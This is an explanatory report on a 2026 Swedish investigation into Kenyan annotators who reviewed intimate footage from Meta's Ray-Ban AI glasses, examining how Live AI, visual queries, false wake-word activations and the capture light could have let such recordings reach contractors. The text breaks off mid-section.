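# What Kenyan annotators saw in footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses: the 2026 Swedish investigation

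## The glasses, the annotators and how the newspapers investigated

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi had watched intimate recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses while labelling data for the company's AI. The workers described footage of naked people, people using the toilet, sex and bank cards, and said one pair of glasses had kept recording after the owner took them off.

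Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom wrote the article, which appeared in English as *Meta's AI Smart Glasses and Data Privacy Concerns: Workers Say "We See Everything"* (February 2026). Their main sources worked for Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing company. Many were annotators, who label images, video, sound or text so that an AI system can learn from the labels, or check what the system has produced. Sama did this work for Meta until Meta ended the contract that spring, as Ars Technica reported in *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

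Whether an annotator could see a recording from somebody's bedroom depends on which function of the glasses made it. Meta handles those functions very differently, and a wearer may not notice the difference.

### The glasses and three uses of the camera

Ray-Ban Meta glasses look much like ordinary Ray-Bans but have a camera, microphones and a touchpad in the frame, and they connect to an app on the wearer's phone. Meta develops them with EssilorLuxottica, the parent company of Ray-Ban and Oakley. The two companies market them as a hands-free camera and an AI assistant that can translate, describe the surroundings and answer questions about what the wearer is looking at, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses say they see users' most intimate moments* (2026).

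The glasses have sold quickly. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) put sales of Ray-Ban Meta since the October 2023 launch at two million pairs. Its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reported more than seven million pairs of AI glasses sold in 2025 alone. The second figure includes Oakley models, so the two are not quite comparable, but UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* adds them up to about nine million. Revenue from AI glasses still almost doubled in the second quarter of 2026, after the Swedish articles appeared, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026).

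The simplest use of the camera is to take a photo or video, by hand or with a voice command. The glasses save the file in their own gallery, and the wearer can then import it to the gallery on the phone. A small white light on the front of the frame, called the capture light, blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video recording. On models after the first-generation Ray-Ban Stories, the camera stops working if something blocks the light, as Meta (2026) explains.

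The camera also serves Meta AI, the assistant in the glasses. When a wearer asks about something in view (a "visual query" in this report), the glasses capture what the camera sees and send it to Meta, and the assistant answers aloud. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short paper about people who find themselves near the glasses, gives the examples of a traveller who asks whether a parking sign means a fine and a person with a visual impairment who asks where in the room the keys are. When the function arrived in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the question. Late that year Meta dropped this requirement, and the software began to infer from the wording of a question whether it needed a picture, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*. The change made the assistant easier to use, but it also made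 an unwanted picture more likely when the assistant wrongly detects the words "Hey Meta" and starts by accident. Since a further change that MacRumors (2025) reported in April 2025, the assistant has been able to use the camera by default, unless the wearer turns "Hey Meta" off.

According to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, Meta stores the pictures taken for visual queries, but they never reach the wearer's camera roll, so a person scrolling through the gallery on their phone gets no reminder that they exist.

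After saying "Hey Meta, start live AI," the wearer can talk with the assistant without repeating the wake phrase, for example about a recipe or the arrangement of a living room. According to Meta's help page *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the camera and microphone stay active until the wearer pauses or ends the session by voice or with the touchpad. Meta offers live AI in English in the United States and Canada.

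Many of the workers' accounts mention videos, but a visual query, according to UploadVR, takes a single frame. If that is right, and if Meta's description of its system is complete, a video clip on an annotator's screen should come from a Live AI session or from a recording the wearer later chose to share with Meta. Clips from Live AI would also be more likely to show homes in North America than in Sweden. But the Swedish article describes the assistant as processing voice, text, images and "sometimes video", without tying the video to one mode, and the reporters could not trace any particular clip to the function that made it.

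A bystander, meaning anyone in the picture who is not wearing the glasses, has even less information. UploadVR repeats Meta's assurance that the capture light comes on whenever the camera captures anything, and adds that this is true. Meta's own paper contradicts it. According to the paper, the light comes on for photos, videos and streaming but can stay off for AI features, except on the first Ray-Ban Meta model of 2023, whose hardware always switches it on. Meta argues that people stop noticing a light that blinks all the time, and that someone who wants a menu translated does not intend to keep a picture of the restaurant. It promises to remove key identifying information instead of using the light. The argument about intent addresses what the wearer plans to do with the picture, but barely addresses a bystander's objection that Meta's contractors may see it.

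Live AI appears to be an exception. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a question-and-answer sheet for shop staff, says the light stays on throughout a session and goes off when the wearer pauses or ends it.

### What leaves the wearer's devices

Meta's answer to who can see gallery photos and videos is "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them." It also says that it does not train its AI on them. The sheet for shop staff extends this promise to photos taken by voice command. Saying "Hey Meta, take a photo" saves a picture to the private gallery, but asking "Hey Meta, what is this?" sends one to Meta.

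The privacy policy that Meta (2025) applies to its wearable products lists three situations in which the company processes photos and videos from the glasses:

- the wearer has turned on cloud processing;
- the wearer interacts with Meta AI;
- the wearer uploads the material to a Meta service such as Facebook or Instagram.

Cloud processing is optional, but some functions need it, such as sending photos to friends by voice. When it is on, Meta keeps the gallery files on its servers for 30 days. Engadget reports that Meta says it does not use their content for AI training in this case either.

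The Swedish investigation concerns material from interactions with Meta AI. Under its policy, Meta may use images and voice recordings from these interactions to improve its products, including the models behind the assistant. *Regulator contacts Meta over workers watching intimate AI glasses videos*, Vallance's March 2026 report for the BBC, includes Meta's statement that it sometimes uses contractors to review data people share with Meta AI, in order to improve the experience. Meta also told the BBC that the data is automatically filtered to protect privacy before reviewers see it, for instance by blurring faces.

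In that statement, Meta uses the word "share" more broadly than most people do. Sharing a photo usually means picking it out and sending it to somebody, but Meta also counts visual queries, where a picture goes along with the wearer's question. A wearer could read the statement and wrongly conclude that it concerns only people who post their videos.

Some coverage has added to the confusion. Fortune (2026) wrote that the workers saw the footage "thanks to users who opt into data sharing". The glasses have an opt-in setting called "Additional Data", but it covers how people use the device and how well it performs, and Meta states on its help page that it does not include photos and videos. Declining it during setup would therefore not keep a visual query away from reviewers. UploadVR found no way to opt out of human review while still using Meta AI, whereas Google lets Gemini users opt out,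 and Apple made the practice opt-in for Siri after a similar scandal in 2019. A technology blogger at Pixel Envy had expected material like this to fall under the optional setting, but found that it belonged to the data collection nobody can refuse (*Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data*).

According to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta also stores by default recordings and transcripts of what people say to the assistant, normally for up to a year, and "trained reviewers" listen to some of them. Meta changes the pitch of the voice before reviewers hear it. Wearers can delete recordings in the app, and Engadget notes that those in the European Union can still refuse to have them stored.

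### What an annotator does

Annotation is repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments* lists the tasks at Sama: drawing boxes around objects in a picture, labelling each object, checking transcriptions and reviewing the quality of other people's work.

Suppose a wearer stands in a kitchen and asks, "Hey Meta, what can I cook with these?" The glasses capture one image, which shows two onions, a carton of eggs and a frying pan on the counter. It also shows two things the wearer wasn't thinking about, a phone bill beside the pan and somebody's bare arm at the edge of the frame.

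An annotator opens the image and draws a tight rectangle around the first onion. The software stores the rectangle as four numbers: its distances from the left and top edges of the image, its width and its height. The annotator picks "onion" from a list, then does the same for the second onion, the eggs and the pan. Depending on the instructions, the bill and the arm may need boxes too.

Checking the answer is a separate job. The reviewer reads the transcript of the question, perhaps corrects a word that the speech software transcribed wrongly, and compares the assistant's reply with the picture. If the reply was a recipe for an omelette with garlic, but the picture shows eggs and no garlic, the reviewer gives the answer a low mark for accuracy and perhaps a better one for usefulness. UploadVR describes ratings of this kind, and the workers told the Swedish reporters that they read transcripts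 to check whether the assistant had answered adequately.

During training, the model draws its own box around the onion, and a program compares it with the annotator's. A common measure divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the model's is 50 pixels too far to the right, they share 5,000 square pixels out of 15,000, a score of one third. Training adjusts the model to bring these scores closer to one across a very large number of images. Ratings of the assistant's replies serve a similar purpose by giving developers examples of good and bad ones.

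Meta needs people for this because the software cannot reliably detect its own mistakes. If a model mistakes an onion for a garlic bulb, its output may still look right. In its voice notice, Meta gives the example of a wearer who says "Hey Meta, next song". A reviewer can check whether the next song actually played. The company says reviewers are particularly useful for requests that machines are likely to misinterpret, such as those spoken in a dialect or with an accent. Machines also do some of the labelling. For SAM 3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images, AI systems first proposed the outlines, and human and AI annotators then checked and corrected them, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*.

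An annotator drawing a box around the onions has to look at the counter, and so also sees the bill and the arm. Even a filter that blurred every face would leave the rest of a kitchen or bathroom visible.

Developers can also get such pictures without using customers' recordings. For *CRAG-MM* (2025), a test of how well AI systems answer questions about images, researchers recruited vendors who wore smart glasses, including Ray-Ban Meta, and photographed things on request or during their daily lives. This produced about 6,200 first-person images, 15 per cent of them deliberately dark, blurred, rotated or otherwise imperfect. The vendors knew that they were collecting data. Customers' recordings are much more sensitive because they capture the questions people really ask in the places where they really are, which is also what a paid collection can only imitate.

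### How the reporters worked

Lepapa is a freelance investigative journalist in Nairobi whom the Media Council of Kenya named Journalist of the Year at its 2022 awards, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's profile *Naipanoi Lepapa*. Nag's (2026) *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale*, in the Norwegian daily Klassekampen, describes Lindblom as a Swedish investigative reporter who has long been interested in misconduct at technology companies and has written a book about Amazon. Lepapa, Lindblom and Abdigadir spoke to more than thirty Sama employees at different levels of the company, and met workers at a Nairobi hotel, away from the office.

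None of the employees appears under their real name. They had signed extensive confidentiality agreements and feared losing their jobs, which for many were the way out of poverty. These are ordinary reasons for anonymity, but readers cannot check who a given witness is, which project they worked on or when.

The thirty people interviewed did not all see the intimate footage. According to the coverage, "several" of them annotated video, images or speech for Meta, while others worked on projects unrelated to the glasses. Some scenes, including the one with the glasses on the bedside table, come from a single worker's account.

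The reporters had a second group of sources in the United States, former Meta employees, some of whom had watched annotation take place on several of the company's projects. They said that sensitive material was not supposed to be used for training and that software blurred faces automatically, but one of them conceded that the algorithms sometimes miss, especially in difficult light. This supports what the Kenyan workers said about the system, but it does not confirm any of the scenes they described.

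Lepapa, Abdigadir and Lindblom also bought a pair of the glasses to see what data the device sent. They asked Meta where the reviewed images came from, whether recordings from a country such as Sweden could reach workers abroad, and what kept sensitive material away from annotators. After two months, a spokesperson in London sent a written statement that described how data moves from the glasses to the phone app and referred to the terms of use and the privacy policy. According to Help Net Security, the statement did not answer the questions directly.

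The reporters never saw the footage that Sama's annotators handle and had no access to the rooms where they work. They disclosed this limit, and Ars Technica noted it in *Workers report watching Ray-Ban Meta-shot footage of people using the bathroom* (2026). Workers could not easily have brought out proof, because the office is monitored by cameras and staff may not take phones inside. Vallance quotes Sama's confirmation that it bans personal devices from its production floors. These rules protect the people in the recordings from a leak, but they also mean that the public has only the workers' testimony for every scene described in the following sections.

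The core of the annotators' testimony is hard to dismiss. Several of them described similar material, former Meta staff independently described the same process from the company's side, and Meta itself confirms that contractors review what reaches its assistant. Annotators are also good witnesses to what was on the screen, since their job was to look at it closely.

Annotators are less reliable about anything outside the frame. They could tell from the furniture that a home looked Western and guess that a wearer had forgotten the camera, but they did not know who lived there or see how the recording began. They could not necessarily tell a customer's clip from one made by a paid data collector, though a collector seems unlikely to have handed in most of what they described. Their accounts also don't show how common such recordings are. UploadVR reports that Meta sends reviewers a portion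 of the assistant's responses, but doesn't say how Meta picks them. If Meta favours interactions that went wrong, unusual recordings would reach Sama far more often than they occur among wearers.

The article came out on 27 February 2026. Most of the international coverage followed in March, including reports by TechCabal on the 4th and Ars Technica on the 5th, which used a machine translation of the Swedish. These later reports add statements from Meta and Sama, reactions from regulators and explanations of the product. They rely on the interviews by Lepapa, Abdigadir and Lindblom for what the annotators saw, so they add no evidence for any particular scene.

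## Glasses left recording on a bedside table

One Sama worker told the newspapers about a video in which a man took off his glasses, laid them on a bedside table and left the room. A little later, the worker said, "his wife comes in and changes her clothes" (quoted in A Learning Day, *The cost of the smarts behind smart glasses*, 2026). The two-sentence quotation omits when and where the man recorded the clip, how long it ran, and what the annotators had to label in it.

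The worker saw a man put down the glasses and go out, and then a woman come in and change. It is a guess, though perhaps a good one, that she was his wife. The worker may have heard them talking or seen a wedding photo, but mentions neither in the quotation. The man probably forgot about the camera, but the clip would have looked much the same to the worker if he had left it running on purpose. The worker also doesn't mention whether the woman noticed anything.

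The order of events in the account implies that the camera kept running while one person left and another arrived and undressed, which probably took a minute or more. The camera must also have faced the room, which suggests the man put the glasses down with the arms open, as people do when they expect to pick them up again soon.

### What could have kept the camera running

The most obvious explanation for the footage is an ordinary video. According to Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses*, a wearer starts one by holding down the capture button or saying "Hey Meta, take a video", and ends it by pressing the button again or saying "Hey Meta, stop". The button is on the right arm near the hinge, about where many people grip their glasses to take them off, so a wearer could conceivably start a video by accident while doing so.

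However, a forgotten video stops automatically. Meta's *Guide to shooting POV with AI glasses* gives a default limit of 30 seconds, which wearers can raise in the app to three minutes on most models and five on the Oakley Meta Vanguard. Everything the worker described would barely fit in 30 seconds but would fit in three minutes.

It is harder to explain how an ordinary video would have left the wearer's private gallery and reached Nairobi. UploadVR says that neither Meta nor its subcontractors view videos people record on purpose, so the man would have had to share the clip with Meta later, for instance by using Meta AI on it. He would presumably have watched it first. A secret recording is also less likely, because a man covertly filming his partner would have little reason to share the video with Meta.

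Hyperlapse, a time-lapse mode, can run for up to 30 minutes. Meta speeds up the result tenfold, so two minutes in a bedroom would become twelve seconds of sped-up movement, which the worker would probably have mentioned. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) date Hyperlapse to mid-December 2025, only about ten weeks before the Swedish article came out.

Live AI fits the scene much better, because the camera stays on until the wearer pauses or ends the session. Meta's help page gives no maximum session length, so the practical limit may be the battery. Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks* estimates that the battery might last an hour in this mode on the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta and the Oakley Meta HSTN. Live AI also routinely sends the images to Meta, because the assistant needs them to answer.

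A wearer could also easily leave a session open by mistake. Suppose the man had asked the assistant which shirt went with his trousers (Android Central lists fashion advice among the uses Meta recommends). He gets his answer, says "Stop" and takes off the glasses. In Live AI, "Stop" only interrupts the assistant. To end the session he would have to say "Stop live AI" or press and hold the touchpad. According to another Meta help page, outside Live AI "Hey Meta, stop" ends a video and "Stop" ends an ordinary conversation with the assistant. A wearer used to those commands could reasonably think that "Stop" had turned the camera off.

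He might not find out later either. Meta tells wearers they can review and delete transcripts of their Live AI sessions in the app, but does not mention a way to watch the video. If nobody spoke to the assistant while the woman was changing, the transcript might contain nothing about her.

Annotators may use the word "video" for a rapid series of still images. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* describes "a continuous series of low-resolution images (similar to Live AI)". If Live AI sends stills in rapid succession, a reviewer who sees them one after another could easily call them a video, and they would still show a man leaving and a woman coming in.

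An accidental activation, in which the assistant wrongly detects "Hey Meta", does not by itself explain this footage, because the visual query that may follow captures only one frame. One frame could show a woman changing her clothes, but not a man walking out before she arrived. Meta's *Session lifecycle*, a page for software developers, also distinguishes sessions with sustained access to the camera from short "transactions" such as a "Hey Meta" request.

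By default, the microphone stays on briefly after a request so the wearer can ask a follow-up question without repeating the wake phrase. Meta mentions only the microphone. Even if talk in the bedroom had set off several more queries, they would have produced a handful of separate pictures. UploadVR suggests that accidental activation can also lead to video clips through Live AI, but a Live AI session has its own command. The assistant would have to mistake other speech for the wake phrase, and the words after it for "start live AI". That could happen, but a simpler explanation is that the man started a session himself and forgot to end it.

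Autocapture records short clips automatically and assembles them into a highlights film. The version that uses Meta AI to pick the moments came out in May 2026, three months after the article, so it can't be the source of the bedroom footage. An earlier version is an unlikely source because it relies on signals from a Garmin sports device.

The man may also have been a paid data collector, not a customer, who forgot to stop recording and submitted the file without checking it. In that case, the limits and sharing rules for customers would explain little, because he would have chosen to submit the file.

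Of the functions customers use, Live AI therefore fits best, so the bedroom would probably be in the United States or Canada.

### Whether taking the glasses off stops the camera

The glasses have sensors that can detect when nobody is wearing them. In *Glasses not detecting I'm wearing them*, a thread on Meta's community forum, the user GabrieleCancelli described turning on a function that pauses the glasses when they are taken off. With the function off, the glasses stayed active all the time and the battery ran down faster. Meta's support account replied that the function uses proximity sensors on the arms of the frame, and that dirt or a loose fit can interfere with them. In this case the glasses went to standby while the owner was wearing them, which is harmless to privacy, but the opposite error would leave them active on a table.

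The thread shows that an owner could turn the pause on and off, but not what the factory setting is or whether the pause applies to a recording already under way.

Meta is more specific about other companies' phone apps, which can receive pictures from the glasses through a developer toolkit. According to Meta's *Integration overview*, a person can pause or stop such an app's session by tapping the glasses, closing the hinges, or taking the glasses off "when wear detection is enabled". Closing the hinges is the most reliable of the three because it cuts the Bluetooth connection and stops any active stream.

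For example, a developer's log from May 2026 records that an app tried to start a video session while the glasses' status showed that nobody was wearing them (Encache, 2026). The glasses ended the session within milliseconds. Encache concluded that version 0.7.0 of Meta's toolkit keeps a camera session active only while somebody is wearing the glasses. This is one developer's diagnosis of a bug, but it agrees with Meta's documentation.

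Meta can end a camera session when the glasses come off, and by May 2026 it apparently did so for outside apps. It is less clear whether it does the same for its own functions. For autocapture, Meta lists taking off the glasses and closing the hinges as a way to end a session. For Live AI it lists only the voice commands and the touchpad, and its instructions for ordinary videos do not mention removal either. This is weak evidence that removal has no effect, because help pages often omit details. The worker's account is stronger evidence, at least for one pair of glasses with the software it had at the time. In that account, the camera kept running after the man put the glasses down, whichever function was running.

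Whether the glasses kept recording may have depended on whether he folded them. If folding the arms stops Live AI, as it does autocapture and outside apps, he would have ended the session without thinking about it. If he left the arms open, ending the session would have depended on the proximity sensors and how Meta had programmed the glasses to respond to them.

### The capture light

Meta says the capture light always comes on with the camera. Its own paper on bystanders shows that this is not always true, but it may well be true of the glasses on the bedside table. If Sunglass Hut's sheet for shop staff is correct about Live AI, the light should have been on for both functions that best explain a continuous recording.

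The recording light and the camera both face forward, so a woman in front of the camera was also more or less in front of the light. But to realise she was being recorded, she would have had to look at a pair of glasses on a bedside table, notice a white dot on the frame and know what it meant. On the Ray-Ban Meta the light is two millimetres across, up from 0.9 on the earlier Ray-Ban Stories, according to Meta. Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording* describes it as bright enough to notice in daylight but harder to spot without looking directly at the glasses, which people have little reason to do when nobody is wearing them.

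Many people do not recognise the recording light even when somebody is wearing the glasses. The YouTuber Ryan Osmond found that people mostly could not tell when such glasses were recording, in a video described by Columbia Journalism Review. Carleton University notes that European privacy regulators have criticised the light for being small. The Next Web's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* reports that in June 2026 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wrote that such technical signals "have only a limited range and therefore appear insufficient". The CNIL also holds that wearers must respect the privacy of the people they film and obtain consent where appropriate.

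The glasses make sounds when a recording starts and stops, but these are meant for the wearer. Meta considers it impractical to use a shutter sound that others could hear at a distance. Nobody was wearing the glasses on the bedside table, and the woman came in after the recording had begun.

Even someone who recognises the light can tell only that the camera is on, not whether it is recording a video that stays on the owner's phone or running a Live AI session that sends pictures to Meta. A partner who saw the light might ask the man to delete the clip, and he could search his gallery in good faith and find nothing.

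Meta's 2026 changes to the light addressed a different problem, wearers who hide it. Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* reports that the existing check for a covered light stopped people who taped over it, but did not detect that some owners had drilled it out altogether. In July 2026, a mandatory update for the Ray-Ban, Oakley and Meta-branded models began disabling the camera on glasses whose light had been physically tampered with or destroyed. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services and takes legal action against people who sell them.

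The glasses still checked the light only when a recording started, so a wearer could begin filming and then cover it. On 27 August Alex Himel, a Meta vice president, announced that the camera would now also stop if something covered the light during a recording. Kuo (2026) points out in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* that Meta has not published how often the glasses repeat the check, and that a long interval would let a wearer record some footage before the camera stops. Kuo also cites an Engadget report from that month that a two-dollar sticker defeated the light without the glasses detecting it. Himel maintains that only a tiny minority of wearers try to get around the protections.

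None of this would have helped the woman in the bedroom. Nobody in the worker's account covered or damaged the light, and it may have been on the whole time. The August update could help if a wearer puts the glasses face down on a bedspread, since the fabric would cover the light, but the camera would capture little then anyway.

Meta's publicity campaign addresses the problem somewhat more directly. According to Tom's Guide's *Less pervert-y?*, the company launched online videos and large billboards in August to teach people what the flashing light means, with the first billboard in Los Angeles. Someone who has seen these ads may react to the light on the street, but at home the ads help only if that person also notices the glasses.

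Future models may use the light less consistently. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Meta is testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would record sound continuously and take a picture every few seconds. According to the report, executives have discussed leaving the light off while the glasses do this, although the plans could change. Meta would not store the raw footage. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on internal prototypes. Unless such glasses stopped recording when the wearer took them off, they could record from a bedside table even if nobody had forgotten to end a session.

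### Do the glasses "keep recording"?

Some coverage treated the scene as typical of how the glasses work. WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026) quotes an unnamed annotator describing glasses "that keep recording when you take them off and set them on your nightstand". WeeTracker does not say who interviewed this annotator. Its opening sentence says, more cautiously, that the camera "might still be recording" when somebody sets the glasses down.

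One worker described one clip in which the camera kept recording after the man took the glasses off. If the account is accurate, this can happen, but it does not show that the glasses normally behave this way. Most uses of the camera also end quickly. A visual query captures a single frame, and an ordinary video stops after 30 seconds unless the owner has changed the setting. Only a function with no short time limit, such as Live AI, could record a bedroom for most of an hour.

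Annotators are also badly placed to judge how often the glasses keep recording after someone takes them off. Suppose the glasses stop correctly 99 times out of 100. Those 99 clips end, and an annotator has no reason to remember them. The hundredth shows a woman undressing, and the annotator tells a reporter about it. Annotators could give the same testimony whether the glasses nearly always stop on removal or never do.

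Meta's general assurance does not settle the matter either. Meta writes in *Privacy, built in every pair* that recording happens only when the wearer "deliberately activates it", by voice or button. That could be true of the man in the clip, who may have started the session on purpose, but the problem for the woman was that it didn't end. Meta also advises wearers to turn the glasses off in sensitive places. It gives a doctor's office, a locker room and a school as examples, but does not mention the bedroom, where many people take their glasses off every night.

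An owner in the United States or Canada could test the most likely explanation in a few minutes by starting a Live AI session, putting the glasses down with the arms open, and asking the assistant a while later what it can see. The result would apply only to the current software, which may have changed since the man in the clip put his glasses on the table, before the end of February 2026.

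## Living rooms, toilets and people undressing

Only one worker described the glasses on the bedside table, but several had watched people undress or use the bathroom. The Decoder reports that several workers told the newspapers about clips of people changing clothes or walking naked out of bathrooms. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* quotes one who said they saw everything "from living rooms to naked bodies".

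The living room footage is the least surprising, because wearers ask Meta AI about things at home, and an assistant that is supposed to recognise floor lamps needs pictures of them in ordinary rooms. The workers thought the homes looked Western. An annotator who draws a box around somebody's lamp is doing the work Meta hired Sama to do, although the owner may never have imagined a stranger studying the room.

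The toilet and undressing scenes are harder to explain as normal use. The camera faces away from the wearer, so wearers record their own bodies only when they look down or stand in front of a mirror. A clip of somebody using the toilet could show either the wearer or another person. In other accounts, the wearer still had the glasses on when a partner came out of the bathroom naked, so the person filmed was clearly a bystander.

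Ray-Ban Meta frames can take prescription lenses, so it is understandable that people had them on in these places. Someone who needs glasses to see will wear them into the bathroom.

One worker thought the people in the videos didn't know they were being recorded: "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." That is a sensible guess, since few people would choose to send Meta a video of themselves on the toilet. The camera may have started by accident, or the wearer may have started it and forgotten. Or the wearer may have known that the camera was on, but not that anybody would look at the footage.

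A blind wearer, for example, might ask the glasses in the shower which bottle is the shampoo. Engadget notes that Meta has heavily promoted the glasses for accessibility and that Live AI can be especially helpful to people who are blind or have low vision. This wearer has a good reason to use the camera in a bathroom but cannot easily check what else is in the frame.

The worker's reasoning also applies only to the person recording. A partner coming out of the bathroom hadn't decided to record anything, so we can't infer from the footage what the partner knew. The partner still probably didn't know, because the glasses look much like any others.

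### From a misheard phrase to an annotator's screen

UploadVR connects the intimate pictures with accidental activation. The microphones have to pick up speech before anyone says "Hey Meta" so that the glasses can detect the phrase. Software compares the incoming sound with the wake phrase and starts the assistant if the match is close enough. The developer of any such detector has to choose how close the match must be. A stricter setting prevents more accidental activations but also misses more people who really said "Hey Meta", particularly in a noisy street or with an unfamiliar accent. Meta acknowledges that accidental activations happen and calls them "false wakes".

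When the glasses wake by mistake, they record sound. They also take a picture only if the assistant interprets the next words as a question about something in view. When Meta introduced visual queries in early 2024, users had to say "look and tell me" to ask one, which hardly anybody says by chance right after something that sounds like "Hey Meta".

The update in late 2024 made the second much more likely. The assistant began to infer from the question whether it needed the camera, so asking "what kind of plant is this?" was enough to trigger it. UploadVR reported at the time that the same update let wearers ask for a reminder of something they had seen, such as where they parked, and call a phone number on a poster. More kinds of sentences could therefore trigger the camera, including many that people say to each other at home.

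In an invented example, a man in Ohio is wearing his Meta glasses in the bathroom while his girlfriend steps out of the shower. He says, "Hey, met a plumber today. What's that on the wall?" In much of American English, "met a" and "Meta" sound the same, so the glasses start the assistant. It transcribes what follows and classifies the last sentence as a question about something in view. The camera then captures one frame, which shows his girlfriend naked in front of a damp patch above the tiles.

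The glasses send the picture to Meta. A second or two later, the assistant says the mark looks like damp or mould. Slightly annoyed, the man says "stop" and goes on talking about the plumber. He knows the assistant started by mistake, but he may not realise it took a picture, and the picture won't appear in his gallery.

Meta then selects the exchange for review. If the filter works, it blurs the woman's face. An annotator in Nairobi opens the picture beside a transcript and the assistant's reply, and has to judge whether the reply was accurate and useful, which it was. If Meta's software has cut the transcript down to "What's that on the wall?", the annotator can't tell that the man was talking to somebody else.

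Annotators could see this regularly even if it rarely happens to any one wearer. If a million pairs of glasses each started by accident once a week, and one start in a hundred led to a picture, Meta would receive 10,000 unwanted pictures a week. If it sent one in a thousand of those to reviewers, they would see ten a week, or about 500 a year. Most would show something harmless, such as a messy kitchen. These rates are made up, because Meta has not published the real ones, but they illustrate how a wearer could never have a problem while an annotator sees private pictures every month.

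Meta has one safeguard specifically for these mistakes. According to its voice notice, when its systems detect that a wearer did not mean to start the assistant, Meta labels the recording as a false wake and deletes it within 90 days of detecting the mistake. Meta does not promise to keep the recording from reviewers before then. If the systems miss the mistake, which may happen when the words sound exactly like the wake phrase, Meta can keep the recording for the usual period of up to a year.

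The notice is also about sound. Meta writes that deleting a recording and its transcript deletes "the data associated with that interaction". That might include a picture, but the examples Meta gives are the hardware version of the glasses and the length of the audio. A wearer can't be sure from this notice that a bathroom picture is gone.

Wearers can check for accidental activations in the phone app's voice activity log, where they can review their recordings and delete them one by one or all at once. Engadget warns that people will probably be surprised by how many recordings they find, even if they rarely talk to the assistant. The man in Ohio could find his remark about the wall there, but he would have to work out for himself that the assistant had needed a picture to answer it, and remember who was standing in front of him.

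### Accident or forgetfulness

Accidental activation is a good explanation for a single picture of a naked person, but many of the accounts describe videos. Live AI explains the videos better than a misheard question does, as in the bedside table case.

The wearer probably started a session on purpose and then stopped thinking about the camera. Someone might use Live AI for help putting up a shelf in the hallway, know that the session is on, but be concentrating on the screws and look up when the bathroom door opens. Or they might finish the shelf, forget to end the session and go to the toilet. Either would produce the kind of clip the workers described without any software error. Meta's reply to the newspapers, as PetaPixel quotes it, began "When live AI is being used", which suggests that Meta thought this mode was relevant to their questions.

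The workers' accounts don't establish whether a session was started by accident or started deliberately and then forgotten, because the two can look identical on the screen. The wearer's words would be better evidence. "Hey, met a plumber today" would suggest an accident, since it sounds like the wake phrase "Hey Meta", while "which of these is the conditioner?" would suggest deliberate use of the assistant. Some annotators at Sama read transcripts, but the worker who thought that the people were unaware based this on what people would want to record and did not mention anything they had said.

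The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Meta could reduce accidental activations by making the wake phrase harder to trigger or by bringing back a spoken command for the camera, but neither change would help with the person putting up the shelf. For forgotten sessions, the glasses could remind the wearer every few minutes that the camera is on, or end the session when nobody has spoken to the assistant for a while.

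Some wearers deliberately asked the assistant a question and saw no problem with the picture, but were wrong about who would look at it. Meta told them little about this. When visual queries worked only in the United States and Canada, the company at first would not tell TechCrunch how it used the images, and only later confirmed that it could use them to improve its AI, according to PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice*. According to Engadget's August 2026 guide, Meta still doesn't make the human review clear when somebody uses one of the AI features. The remedy for these wearers would be a plain warning when the assistant turns on the camera.

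### Whose homes the annotators saw

The workers' impression that the homes were Western fits what is known about where the features were available, but it doesn't much narrow down where the footage came from. Before the European launch, visual queries worked only in the United States, Canada and Australia, according to Meta (2025). Customers in the European Union got them in April 2025. That same week, Meta extended Live AI to owners in the United States and Canada, according to Android Central's *Meta Ray-Bans roll out Live AI and Live Translation*.

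In March 2026, UploadVR still described Live AI as limited to those two countries. A Chinese-language version of Meta's help page, *如何在 AI 眼鏡上使用 Live AI*, listed the same two in late July. So if the videos came from Live AI, most of the bathrooms in them were probably in North America.

A still picture could have come from more places. Meta's *AI glasses supported countries* listed Sweden in March 2026, along with Chile, Japan and South Korea. An annotator in Nairobi might be able to tell a flat in Seoul from one in Toronto, but would find it much harder to tell a flat in Toronto from one in Melbourne.

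Reviewers may also have started seeing footage from European homes later than footage from elsewhere. Sunglass Hut's sheet for shop staff gives 27 May 2026 as the date from which Meta uses EU interactions with Meta AI to improve the assistant. If this is correct, pictures from Swedish bathrooms should not have been part of that work when the newspapers did their interviews. But the year may be a misprint, because Meta began training its AI on Europeans' public posts and conversations with Meta AI on 27 May 2025. If the correct year is 2025, Swedish pictures could have reached reviewers for about nine months before the article came out.

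### The person who isn't wearing the glasses

The girlfriend of the man in the Ohio bathroom is in an even worse position than he is, because he bought the glasses, accepted Meta's terms and can control how he uses them. The terms, as quoted by PetaPixel, allow "automated or manual (human)" review of conversations with the assistant. They also advise him not to share information that he doesn't want the AI to use and keep. He may never have read the terms, but he could have. He could also turn off "Hey Meta", go through the voice log, or put the glasses away.

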